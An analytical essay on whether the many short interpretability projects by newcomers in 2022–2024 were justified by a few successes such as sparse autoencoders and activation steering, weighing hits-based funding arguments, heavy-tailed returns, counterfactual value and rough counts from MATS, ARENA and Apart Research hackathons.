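# Did a few successes justify many cheap interpretability projects by newcomers?

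## The argument and the research it defends

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. An automatic training process sets the constants in that arithmetic, billions of them in a large language model, by adjusting them little by little. Engineers can therefore build a working chatbot without knowing what procedure it follows to answer a question. Most machine learning research studies a model's inputs and outputs, but mechanistic interpretability researchers study the arithmetic in between and try to recover the procedure, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

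This can work completely on very small systems. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, trained a tiny network to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round to zero at 113 as a clock does at twelve. He found that the network converts each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations and reads the answer off the result. Nobody could explain a full-size language model this way between 2022 and 2024, but the field appealed to people worried about AI risk in large part because they hoped somebody eventually might. Such an explanation could help because two models can give the same good answers in testing when only one of them would go on behaving well afterwards, and their outputs alone don't show which.

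In those same years, hundreds of students, career changers and independent researchers tried this work, usually through a newcomer project, meaning a short interpretability project by someone new to the field. One defence of their effort is that, even if most of the projects failed, successes as large as sparse dictionary learning and activation steering can justify a great many failures. Both ideas became central lines of research.

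### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. At any one layer they form a list of *n* numbers, or equivalently an arrow in a space of *n* dimensions. Researchers often work on the assumption that certain directions in this space stand for properties of the input, called features, such as French text, a person's name that has just appeared, or an angry tone.

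In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. The smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with arrows 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active, measuring along its own arrow gives 1 and along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can clip to zero. If two are active at once, each measures 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme suits features that seldom occur together. Because of superposition, a single number in the list (a "neuron") may respond to several unrelated things, so inspecting neurons one at a time can mislead researchers.

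Sparse dictionary learning tries to undo this by finding a large set of directions, the dictionary, such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activations in this way. Given an activation vector *a*, the SAE computes a list of non-negative coefficients *f*, most of them zero. It then forms a reconstruction *â* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ, where the *d*'s are the learned directions and *m* is usually much larger than *n*. Training minimises ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₘ). The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises using many directions, and the researcher chooses λ to set the balance between them. To interpret a direction, the researcher collects the texts on which its coefficient is large and tries to say what they have in common, though the training objective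 doesn't guarantee that they share anything a person would recognise.

Activation steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to its activations as it runs. One beginner's exercise starts from 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. The student runs the model on all of them, records the activations at a middle layer, and subtracts the sad average from the happy average to get a vector *v*. As the model writes new replies, the student adds *v*, multiplied by a strength *c*, to the activations at that layer and checks whether the replies are happier. The model's parameters don't change, and the new prompts need not mention mood.

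Both techniques run on small public models, so a student without a laboratory's budget can try them.

### How newcomers entered the field

In December 2022, Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list of research questions aimed mainly at people with no track record in the field (Nanda, 2022). Nanda graded each question by difficulty. An A problem would take a beginner a few days to two weeks after some preparation, a B problem would take at least several weeks, and a C problem could fill an internship of two or three months. D problems were ambitious and only roughly described. The questions ranged from what one neuron does in a one-layer language model to what algorithm a small network uses to add five-digit numbers. Nanda also supplied tutorials and a software library, and a volunteer, Jay Bailey, built a spreadsheet where people could put their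 names beside a problem and look for collaborators. When the safety organisation Apollo Research published its own list of project ideas about a year and a half later, its staff called earlier lists of this kind "very useful for people breaking into the field".

Mentored programmes gave newcomers more support and admitted far fewer of them. The most prominent was MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs each participant with an established researcher for a few months. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues ran the winter 2023–24 round, and their review reports 429 applicants for 63 places. Scholars wrote a research plan, worked mostly in Berkeley and presented their findings to peers and professionals; many then applied for an extension. Nanda's stream began with a month of remote training that ended in a research sprint, and 10 of the 30 people who started it went on to the main phase.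 Interpretability featured in 52% of the final presentations, and the staff planned to reduce that share. The scholars were newcomers to AI safety more than to research; 28% of them had a PhD or were working on one.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a taught course in which participants write a small language model from scratch, practise interpretability techniques and finish with a group project. Someone who had recently run the course said in 2023 that these projects were meant to teach engineering skills and give people experience of working in a group, and that nobody expected them to produce impressive research. Many participants chose interpretability because they spent their days around people who did it. At weekend hackathons, such as those Apart Research organised, teams had about two days to choose a question, run some experiments and write a brief report.

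The gap between newcomers and professionals could be small. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has 29 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and several smaller organisations. MATS lists two of the smaller organisations, Apollo Research and Leap Laboratories, among those its alumni started.

### The argument in premises

Nobody seems to have set down in one place the case that many cheap interpretability projects by newcomers are worthwhile because a few will succeed on a large scale. The parts lie scattered across an essay on philanthropy, grant reports, programme reviews and forum comments. Put together, they run like this:

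1. A newcomer project is cheap. It takes between a weekend and a few months of someone's time, modest computing, and sometimes a mentor's attention.
2. The value of such projects follows a heavy-tailed distribution, that is, a distribution in which a few very large values make up much of the total.
3. Nobody can reliably pick the hits in advance, a hit being a project whose idea grows into a research line that many others pursue.
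4. Two hits have been seen: sparse dictionary learning and activation steering.

The conclusion is that the projects were worth doing as a portfolio, with their costs and results judged together, even if nearly every project came to nothing. In a hits-based argument like this one, a set of mostly failing projects is worthwhile if its rare successes are valuable enough.

A reader could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. A project that takes little money can still have a high opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same people, money and mentoring. The two successes support the portfolio only to the extent of their counterfactual contribution, which is what each project added beyond what others would have found anyway. If a well-funded laboratory would have published the same technique two months later, the newcomers' project made it available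 only two months sooner. The premises also leave out noise, the weak, wrong or redundant results that waste readers' time or mislead later work. Judging the argument therefore requires estimates of how large each of these effects is.

An argument for risky research becomes an argument for many projects only if nobody can pick the hits in advance. If value is heavy-tailed but a good judge can often spot the promising people, the sensible course is to be selective and turn most applicants away. Rocket and colleagues reason this way about MATS. They believe the expected impact of their applicants is long-tailed, so that most of the programme's effect comes from finding and training the most promising. They therefore favour a demanding application process and would rather lose a strong candidate than admit a weak one. For research agendas, they instead aim for a "diverse portfolio of research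 bets", since some agendas may turn out to be unworkable. A public problem list or an open hackathon spreads its bets over people as well as subjects, and only the premise that hits are unpredictable supports that.

### Karnofsky's essay and its conditions

The general idea comes from philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy Project, set it out in a 2016 essay. He starts from expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. A $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths has the same expected value as a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. A funder who cares about the total should therefore not prefer the first grant just because it is safe. Karnofsky was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value was high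 enough, and he suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails.

Karnofsky drew his evidence from history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, the rise in crop yields across the developing world. By one historian's account, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky thought that one such success plus a long list of similar failures would probably still make an excellent record. These examples illustrate well how large a success can be, but they don't show how often one occurs, because he started from famous successes and did not count the failures.

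Karnofsky concluded from this that a funder looking for hits shouldn't require strong evidence beforehand, a high chance of success, or expert agreement, because any of those rules would have screened out the great successes of the past. But he said the funder should ask how important, neglected, and tractable a problem is, and think through the worst plausible outcome of a project as well as the best. Above all, the funder should understand the subject deeply or have a relationship of real trust with someone who does. He wrote that some high-risk projects are much more promising than others, and that actually being overconfident and underinformed, as opposed to looking that way, would be extremely harmful.

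The version of the argument for newcomer interpretability drops much of this. Karnofsky's funder makes bets after long study, while a hackathon organiser lets anyone in and relies on the number of projects. Relying on numbers instead of careful selection can be reasonable when trying an idea takes less effort than evaluating it, which is plausible for a two-day project on a small model. It is much less plausible for three months of supervised work, since an experienced researcher could question the idea for an hour at the start, which is little time by comparison.

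### What funders and programmes have said

Within AI safety, the arguments most similar to this one come from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that often pays individuals to do independent research. In a public question-and-answer session, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) described its approach as hits-based, which made it willing to back projects that would probably fail, but not to renew them once they clearly had. In the same answer, it separately said that a period of funded independent work gives a risky but possibly excellent candidate something to show employers, who are understandably cautious about hiring.

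Zhang, Parikh and colleagues come closer to the subject in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*. They explain that the fund leans towards a grant when one manager is very excited and the rest are lukewarm, on the theory that one person's enthusiasm finds more hits than general mild approval. However, they make this point about a grant for AI safety websites, not about interpretability. Their highlighted grants also include two of $40,000 each, one connected with sparse autoencoders and the other with activation steering. The first grant's stated purpose was to build language-model tools for alignment researchers, and the second paid for turning finished, public steering research into an academic paper, so neither was a straightforward bet on a hit.

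Zhang and colleagues also announce a moderately higher bar for further interpretability grants. Recent advances, some by the fund's own grantees, had brought in other employers and funders, so the next grant in the area mattered less. The earlier grants could still have been good ones, but a hits-based argument about 2022 doesn't automatically justify the next hundred projects.

Programme staff and mentors have mostly given other reasons, such as speed and training. MATS says that since summer 2022 it has tried to "parallelize" AI safety research as far as is prudent, because powerful AI may arrive soon. With more time, it would favour slower, more careful work done in sequence. Nanda told beginners that a project that fails but teaches them skills is "still a big win". This training argument holds even if no newcomer project ever becomes a hit, but it would also support any other subject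 that taught the same skills equally well, so it isn't enough to justify having so many people work on interpretability in particular.

Uncertainty about AI in general gives a third kind of support. After interviewing Ryan Kidd of MATS in January 2026, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* concluded that well-informed people disagree so widely that a portfolio of research bets is the only position one can confidently defend. But that reasoning favours variety across subjects, so it also counts against a cohort in which half the presentations concern one subject.

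### The exchange between Ngo and Segerie

The sharpest argument over whether anyone can judge such research in advance took place in August 2023. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) reviewed the ways interpretability might make AI safer and found nearly all of them weak. Segerie was sceptical of dictionary learning and unsure that steering vectors added much to ordinary prompting. Segerie also used figures to argue that too many junior researchers were choosing the field.

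Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected to this style of reasoning. Ngo wrote that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are "very hard to imagine before those breakthroughs". Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to give a practical case for astronomy. On this view, asking interpretability researchers to name the safety benefit beforehand demands something that great scientists have seldom been able to provide.

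Segerie answered that this "proves too much", since one could defend any line of research with the same reply, including those Ngo would not fund. Segerie argued that the only way to tell promising directions from unpromising ones is to look at the specific arguments for and against each. Ngo then suggested looking for deep problems that show fascinating phenomena, especially where researchers can quickly test their ideas against reality. Ngo thought interpretability met this standard, and that a stricter one would have ruled out almost all the great science of the past.

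Segerie seems right about the first version of Ngo's argument. Because people cannot foresee the uses of a discovery, a field shouldn't be dismissed for lacking foreseen uses, but this is equally true of every basic science and so can't be used to rank them. The test Ngo proposed afterwards is better, since some fields fail it, but it only helps in choosing fields, not in deciding which projects to run within one, or how many. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, replying to the same post, agreed with Ngo that future uses are very hard to predict but still preferred some projects to others. Shah had become less excited about working out by hand how a network performs an algorithmic task, because such projects all apply the same well-tested techniques. Nanda had recommended small algorithmic tasks to beginners as good practice, while conceding that they were less useful than work on real language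 models.

Later events gave some support to Ngo's pessimism about foresight. Segerie, reviewing the post afterwards, admitted being surprised at how well sparse autoencoders worked, because friends had tried the general idea before and it had not seemed to go anywhere. Nanda had devoted a category of the problem list to superposition, but by July 2024 was warning readers that the list was out of date, partly because it did not discuss sparse autoencoders. So a prominent critic and a prominent enthusiast both missed the tool. But Segerie's original post had criticised Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for pursuing dictionary learning, so at least one expert team had picked the direction before it succeeded. In this case, the record roughly supports the claim that most people can't pick winners, but not that nobody can.

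In the first comment, Ngo also agreed that people were "probably overweighting it", going by Segerie's figures on how many junior researchers' projects were about interpretability. This concession matters more for newcomer projects than the rest of the dispute. It is consistent with Ngo's defense of interpretability as a bet worth making, because too many people can pursue a worthwhile bet.

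## Writing the argument as a calculation

Whether too many people are pursuing a worthwhile bet depends on what each further project adds and what it uses up. For a whole portfolio of newcomer projects, the calculation is:

net value = (*N* × *p* × *V* × *c*) + *T* − *D* − *O* − *Z*

*N* is the number of projects, *p* is the chance that each becomes a hit, and *V* is the value of a hit. The counterfactual share, *c*, is the fraction of that value that would not have existed without the newcomers. *T* is training value, the improvement in what participants do afterwards. *D* is the direct cost in labour, stipends and computing, *O* is the opportunity cost, and *Z* is noise. *D* and *O* overlap, because the value of a mentor's week elsewhere already includes the cost of that week. To avoid counting that cost twice, *O* should include only the value beyond *D* that the same people and money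 would have produced elsewhere.

The four premises of the hits-based argument cover *N*, *p*, *V* and *D*. They leave out *c*, *O*, *Z* and *T*, although including *T* would help the defenders' case. The counterfactual share, *c*, deserves the most attention because it multiplies the main benefit. If *c* is zero, that benefit is zero however large *V* is.

Running more projects can't make a losing portfolio worthwhile, because the costs grow with *N* just as the hits do. If the average project loses value, a thousand of them lose about a thousand times as much. But more projects do raise the chance of at least one hit. If *p* is 1 in 500, that chance is 18% for a hundred independent projects and 86% for a thousand. So a visible success is partly evidence that people tried many times.

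Analogies with business tend to leave out the noise term. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an Effective Altruism Forum page about applying venture capital ideas to charity, warns about this. A limited company is almost never worth less than nothing to its shareholders, whatever harm it does, and a prospector can't dig up a negative amount of gold, but a charitable project can leave the world worse off. The harm from a student's interpretability report is usually mild (a false result might waste a week of a reader's time), but it still counts as a negative value.

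The other terms are easy to overestimate. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which updates the ideas in Karnofsky's 2016 essay, acknowledges that the funder's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. The funder's staff see this as a reason to sometimes choose a safer grant over a riskier one that looks better on paper. Multiplication compounds the errors, so someone who overestimates *p*, *V* and *c* by 50% each gets a product more than three times the correct value.

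### A thousand illustrative projects

Suppose, for illustration, that newcomers run 1,000 projects and each takes three researcher-months. That comes to 3,000 researcher-months, or 250 researcher-years. Two projects become hits, and each hit speeds up a research line of 100 people by two months. Each hit saves 200 researcher-months, or about 17 researcher-years, so the two together save about 33 researcher-years. Assume for now that training value, noise and the excess opportunity cost are zero.

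On this measure alone, the newcomers spent 250 researcher-years to save 33. To break even, each hit would have to save 125 researcher-years, which for a line of 100 people means 15 months of acceleration. In general:

break-even months = (projects × months per project) ÷ (hits × people in each line)

In the same example, the result depends heavily on *c*. Suppose each line employs its 100 people for five years, or 500 researcher-years. A person who credits the newcomers with both lines in full counts 1,000 researcher-years of benefit against 250 of work, so the portfolio appears to return four times what went into it. But two months is only about 3.3% of five years. With *c* at that value, the same two hits bring in about 33 researcher-years, less than a seventh of what went into the portfolio.

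None of these inputs is a measurement, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

| Change to the example | Labour spent (researcher-years) | Labour saved (researcher-years) | Break-even acceleration per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 33 | 15 months |
| One hit instead of two | 250 | 17 | 30 months |
| Five hits | 250 | 83 | 6 months |
| Six months of acceleration per hit | 250 | 100 | 15 months |
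| 500 people in each line | 250 | 167 | 3 months |
| Each project takes a quarter of a month | 21 | 33 | 1.25 months |
| A newcomer's month counts as a third of a professional's | 83 | 33 | 5 months |
| Each project also takes half a month from a mentor whose time counts triple | 375 | 33 | 22.5 months |

Two generous changes together reverse the result. If each line has 500 people and newcomers' time is valued at a third of the professional rate, one month of acceleration is enough to justify all the projects. A person can therefore reach either conclusion without using an absurd number, so the calculation is mostly useful for showing which numbers need evidence.

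The inputs also aren't independent. A technique that attracts 500 people probably appealed to several laboratories early on, so one of them might soon have found it anyway. A large *V* therefore suggests a small *c*. Similarly, the quarter-month row is roughly a weekend hackathon with a team of three, and it keeps the hit rate at 1 in 500, though a team with only two days probably has a lower chance.

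The total time falls a lot if people abandon weak projects early. Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, compare research to a financial option: a limited first payment buys the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later. Suppose all 1,000 newcomers spend half a month on a first look and only the most promising 100 continue for the full three months. The total is then 750 months instead of 3,000, and break-even drops from 15 months to under four. This only works if people can usually tell after half a month which projects could become hits.

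### What labour saved leaves out

Measuring everything in labour is convenient because both sides of the calculation are in the same unit. But it values a research line by its headcount, which measures the labour used rather than the value produced. If a technique turns out to be a dead end, a successful project that draws 100 people into it two months sooner has done harm.

The measure can also undervalue acceleration. If a company decides in March whether to release a model, and a method that would have exposed a fault arrives in May, extra labour in May does not make up for the delay. Let *k* be the value of a researcher-year in the accelerated line relative to a researcher-year of whatever the newcomers would otherwise have done. The acceleration needed to break even then falls from 15 months to 15/*k* months, so two months would be enough if *k* were 7.5. That is a high value, perhaps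 possible for people who would otherwise have taken jobs with no bearing on AI risk, but much harder to believe for people who would have worked on a different AI safety problem.

Measuring the benefit in months of acceleration also assumes that the field would eventually have reached the same results without the newcomer. That measure seems about right for a technique that several groups were approaching at once, but it could be far too low for a really odd idea if it led the field in a direction nobody else would have taken.

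Training could easily be the largest term. In the example, the newcomers fall short by about 217 researcher-years. Suppose each project has one participant, and one participant in ten goes on to do research they would not otherwise have done. If each of those hundred people does a little over two years of it, training alone closes the gap. This isn't a demanding condition, but the counterfactual share applies here too, since some participants would have entered the field anyway and other subjects could have taught many of the same skills.

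### Heavy tails and the average of past projects

A natural way to estimate *p* × *V* is to average what past projects achieved. If those results follow a heavy-tailed distribution, the average can be far from *p* × *V*, even with a thousand projects.

There is decent evidence, though not from interpretability, that the returns to innovation are heavy-tailed. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) reviews estimates of the value of new drugs, which fit a power law so extreme that its theoretical average is infinite. But a lognormal distribution fitted better in a sample of about 800 valuable patents. A lognormal is still very uneven, but its average is finite and can be estimated with enough data. Sornette and Zajdenweber had no good data on the returns to research, so they used film takings instead. *Jurassic Park* took over $868 million in 1993, nearly forty times as much as the film ranked hundredth.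 They warn that valuing research over a period with only a few major discoveries is "bound to be highly unreliable". Films are a loose proxy for science, but the warning applies to any record whose total depends on two successes.

The Pareto distribution, the standard textbook power law, illustrates the problem. In its simplest form, every value is at least 1 and the chance that a value exceeds *x* is 1/*x*^α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.2, the true average is α/(α − 1) = 6, but about 88% of values are below 6 and roughly one in 250 is above 100. These rare large values raise the average to 6, and a sample often contains too few of them, which makes its average too low.

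Salazar (2020), in *How to not get fooled by the “Empirical Distribution”*, simulated exactly this case by averaging 1,000 random values and repeating the process 100,000 times. The true average was 6, but half of the simulated averages were below 4.64 and three quarters were below 5.42. Occasionally a single enormous value pushed the average far too high, in one case to about 190,000. Adding data improves the estimate only slowly. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculates that the average of 30 values from a bell curve is as reliable as the average of 543 values from a Pareto distribution with α = 3, which has a much thinner tail than Salazar's. For the "80/20" pattern (α around 1.14), the number of values needed rises by a factor of more than a billion.

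A typical record of a thousand heavy-tailed bets makes the bets look worse than they are, because it lacks the rare, very large successes. A disappointing average therefore isn't strong evidence against newcomer projects. But Salazar's result describes a portfolio picked at random, and people cite interpretability in defence of cheap projects because it had two famous successes. That selection biases the average upwards, while the lack of very large successes biases it downwards, and we can't tell from the record alone which effect is larger.

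Peter Hurford made the same complaint about hits-based philanthropy in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, arguing that the success stories might be survivorship bias and that, with poor selection, the approach could amount to "random giving". Hurford proposed counting the hits of the ten largest foundations over 25 years and dividing by their total spending. He offered $1,500 (later $2,000) to anyone who would do it. The project failed in 2017 because most foundations had no public digital grant records, and the existing records usually began after 2000.

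Salazar's partial remedy is to estimate α from all the data and use it to calculate the average. In the simulations with 1,000 values, half of the averages estimated this way fell between 5.42 and 6.71. But the method requires a value for every project, including those with unremarkable results, and it assumes that the distribution is Pareto. Two well-known successes and many reports with no assigned value don't meet either condition.

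A heavy tail also makes it risky to treat the best result so far as the best available. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes an engineer who builds flood defences to the height of the worst past flood. That flood exceeded every flood before it, so a designer who had followed the same rule earlier would have built too low. If research projects are independent draws from one distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the *n*-th project is the best so far with probability 1/*n* (*Extremes and Records*, 2019). After a thousand projects, the chance of a new best is about 0.1% for the next project, about 9% for the next hundred together, and 50% for the next thousand.

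So the most valuable success may well be still to come, and a defender can reasonably say that the two successes by 2024 are only part of the return on the investment. It may also have already happened and gone unnoticed, since early attempts at the idea behind sparse autoencoders looked unpromising too. But the equal-chances result depends on later projects being as promising as earlier ones, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

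### The return on the next hundred projects

The average return is the total benefit divided by the number of projects. It can differ greatly from the marginal return, which is the benefit that additional projects would add. A funder deciding whether to pay for another hundred projects needs the marginal return.

The best case for continuing comes from venture capital. Othman (2019) analysed thousands of deals on the investment platform AngelList and concluded that investors at the earliest stage should put money into every credible deal, because missing the single best one costs so much. Othman told Kauffman Fellows, a training programme for venture capitalists, that when returns follow this kind of power law, picking more investments raises the expected return. Normally, a larger random selection has the same expected average as a small one. But when the tail is so heavy that the theoretical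 average is infinite, the biggest winner tends to grow fast enough with the number of deals to raise the average too.

This doesn't transfer well to newcomer research. AngelList earns money from investment deals, so it has an interest in the conclusion, and "credible" already implies some selection. More importantly, an investor who owns part of a successful start-up gets paid even if a rival would have launched the same product two months later. Someone who wants to benefit the world has to include *c* in the formula, even though an investor can ignore it. The value of a research line also has an upper limit, since there are only so many researchers to accelerate and problems for them to solve. Because the average is finite, doing more projects makes a hit more likely but doesn't raise the expected value of each project.

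Philanthropists usually assume that returns diminish. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* quotes Open Philanthropy as tending to treat the returns to grantmaking "as logarithmic by default", meaning that each doubling of resources brings the same additional benefit. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gathered data from drug approvals and other fields that seem to fit this pattern. An accompanying theoretical post by Cotton-Barratt explains why it might arise. Suppose that a field has similar numbers of problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If people solve the easiest problems first, each successive order of magnitude takes ten times as much work as the last and yields roughly the same benefit.

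If this law held from the first project, the first 100 of our 1,000 projects would have produced two thirds of the total benefit. The 100 projects after the thousandth would each return about 14% of the past average, so a portfolio that had exactly broken even until then would recover only about 14% of their cost.

This conflicts somewhat with the rest of the hits-based argument, because Cotton-Barratt excludes cases in which one discovery is much larger than the next biggest. In those cases, the actual returns come in jumps that no smooth curve will describe. But Cotton-Barratt had argued in an earlier post that even for a single problem of unknown difficulty, the expected benefit often grows roughly logarithmically with effort. So heavy tails make diminishing returns harder to see, but they give little reason to expect the thousandth project to be as good a bet as the tenth.

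Newcomers make the decline steeper when they choose similar topics. Suppose 1,000 projects each address a different question, and each question has a 1 in 500 chance of leading to a hit that any competent attempt would find. The expected number of hits is two. If the same 1,000 people work on only 200 questions, five to each, the expected number falls to 0.4 for the same labour. The real drop would be smaller, since beginners miss things and a second attempt sometimes catches them. A public list of problems, with names beside the questions, helps spread people out. Standard tutorials and a shared software library probably do the opposite, because everybody learns the same few techniques and looks for somewhere to apply them.

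However, research sometimes creates new easy problems. Cotton-Barratt notes that fields often seem to address more questions as they grow. Once somebody shows that a new tool works, there may be a burst of cheap projects that are more likely to succeed than any available the year before. The marginal return is therefore likely to rise just after a success and fall again as more people enter the field. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for interpretability grants in 2024, which is consistent with such a fall.

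### Judging the bet by its result

Even if the two successes were worth everything that went into all the projects, that wouldn't show that the people who encouraged hundreds of beginners in 2022 had judged well, because the outcome of a decision also depends on luck.

Chance alone could easily make a bad bet look better than a good one. In the example, the portfolio takes 250 researcher-years and has a hit rate of 1 in 500, which gives two expected hits. If each hit is worth 200 researcher-years after adjusting for the counterfactual share, the expected benefit is 400 researcher-years and the portfolio is a good bet. But there is about a 41% chance of one hit or none, in which case the benefit is less than the time spent. If each hit is worth only 100 researcher-years, the expected benefit is 200 and the portfolio is a bad bet, yet there is about a 32% chance of three or more hits, which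 would put it ahead.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3, based on short descriptions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger effect. Even among participants who said that the outcome should not count, ratings of the two versions differed by around 0.64 standard deviations.

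Outcomes are still useful as evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that they can properly change beliefs about a series of similar decisions, just as drawing some cards from a deck tells you something about how many are red. Newcomer projects are such a series, so two hits in a thousand are evidence about *p*. Suppose somebody in 2022 thought the hit rate was equally likely to be 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000. Exactly two hits are about 17 times as probable at the higher rate, so that person should end up about 94% confident in it.

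The 17-to-1 ratio assumes that the person chose to watch interpretability before knowing how it would turn out. At the lower rate, a field with a thousand projects has less than a 2% chance of producing two or more hits. If ten fields each run a thousand projects at that rate, the chance that at least one of them has two or more is about 16%. Someone who picks out the lucky field afterwards and writes about its success has much weaker evidence than the ratio suggests. Even a firm estimate of *p* doesn't show what a hit is worth, or how soon another group would have found it.

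A fair judgement of the decision depends on what people could have known in 2022. Organisers could estimate a project's cost, the number of available mentors and roughly how many others were entering the field. They could not know that sparse autoencoders would become popular, and they had no measured hit rate from elsewhere to use, because Hurford had tried to get one and failed. The reasonable range for *p* was therefore wide and included values at which a thousand projects would probably produce nothing.

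Writing down the odds beforehand can help guard against hindsight. Coefficient Giving's grant investigators forecast the chance that a grant will succeed and track those forecasts over time. The problems on Nanda's list were graded by difficulty, not by how valuable their answers were expected to be. Anyone who wants to know what people expected from these projects has to infer it from whatever they wrote at the time.

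## Counting the projects and estimating the hit rate

The example of 1,000 projects used a round number because nobody seems to have kept a register of newcomer projects. The available partial counts measure different things. MATS counts people, Apart Research counts submitted reports, and the tracking sheet for Nanda's list has one row per problem, however many people tried it. Adding these counts together includes some projects twice and misses others, but it gives a rough idea of the scale.

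### What the programmes counted

MATS's *Winter 2023* lists 58 fellows and 17 mentors for winter 2022–23, and its *Summer 2023* lists 60 fellows and 15 mentors for the next round. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 people, or 46%, responded. That implies about 157 alumni by the end of summer 2023. Adding the 63 scholars from winter 2023–24 brings the total to roughly 220.

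Interpretability accounted for about a fifth of MATS research in summer 2023 and featured in about half of the final presentations the following winter. If its share over all five rounds was between those figures, and each fellow had one project, MATS produced between 44 and 110 interpretability projects. This estimate is rough because some fellows worked in teams and others ran several projects.

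Counting any publication as a hit would set the bar much too low, because most MATS fellows publish something. In the alumni survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Alumni who hadn't published may have been less likely to respond, but a later analysis gives a similar figure. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* records at least one publication for 33 of 51 fellows (65%) from the winter 2023–24 round and its extension.

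Citations are far more uneven. Among thirteen papers from the summer 2023 round, citation counts in mid-2026 ranged from 6 to 1,062, and the top two papers had 62% of the total. MATS reports that its fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers with an h-index of 37, which means at most 37 of those papers have more than 37 citations. A MATS staff member found it plausible that one to five of the summer 2023 scholars accounted for most of that round's impact. That was a guess made soon after the programme ended, but the citation counts are consistent with it.

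Hackathons produced more reports from much less work. Apart Research's *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, a funding application, reports over 900 participants, 13 hackathons and 168 submitted projects on all topics since November 2022. Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* drew 25 entries that month. The mechanistic interpretability event two months later, Alignment Jam (2023), pointed participants to Nanda's list. If a quarter to a half of the 168 projects were on interpretability, hackathons add 42 to 84 projects to the count.

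Participants outnumbered submitted projects by more than five to one. Some teams may have been large, but many people probably started projects they never submitted. Those attempts took time and left no record, so counting only submissions overstates the hit rate.

*Results from the interpretability hackathon* describes what teams found in a weekend. Earlier research had shown that when someone disables the parts of a model that copy a name into its answer, backup parts take over. One team found that these backups have backups too. Another showed that a benchmark for editing facts in a model failed to detect when an edit spilled over into related text. A third compared what a network had learned about Connect Four with the provably best moves. None of these projects became a line of research that many people pursue, so they would not count as hits, though the benchmark finding was useful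 to anyone relying on that benchmark.

Counting every project equally also hides how much they differ in size. Nine hundred people working for two days each comes to 1,800 days, or about 90 working months, while sixty MATS fellows working for twelve weeks comes to about 165 months. All thirteen hackathons together therefore took a little over half as much participant time as one MATS summer, although they produced more projects. Hits per researcher-year is a better measure for comparing the two, because a hackathon can have a far lower hit rate per project and still produce more hits for the same amount of work.

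It is harder to decide whether to count ARENA's group projects. They were meant to teach engineering, so including them would lower the hit rate even though they are weak evidence about newcomer research. But a defender who counts the skills participants gained from them as a benefit of the portfolio must also count the time participants spent.

### What the tracking sheet records

Jay Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* has one column for completed posts, papers and other documents, and another for people who are working on a problem or would like to. The entries are self-reported, and the stored copy covers only the first 98 problems.

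About 19 of those 98 rows list existing work. The count could range from 16 to 20, depending on how strictly one treats doubtful entries. For example, one contributor linked a paper that "may tackle" the problem, and another described a student project as a partial solution. About nine other rows only name someone who was interested, and about 70 have no entry.

Easy problems were more likely to have work listed. Nanda graded 13 of the 98 problems a plain A, and eight of those have work listed, compared with 11 of the other 85. The share also varied by subject. A third of the 33 problems about small algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list or finding the larger of two numbers, have work listed, but none of the 23 about toy language models do.

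The 19 rows cover fewer than 19 newcomer projects. One study of how a network adds numbers takes up two rows, and the row on factual recall links to a paper by established researchers. Two others link to hackathon entries, which are probably already in Apart's total. But plenty of people must have finished something without reporting it. Kunvar's copy of the list on Coda, an online document service, has a similar column for existing work that is mostly blank even for problems with an entry in Bailey's sheet, so what each document records clearly depends on who updated it.

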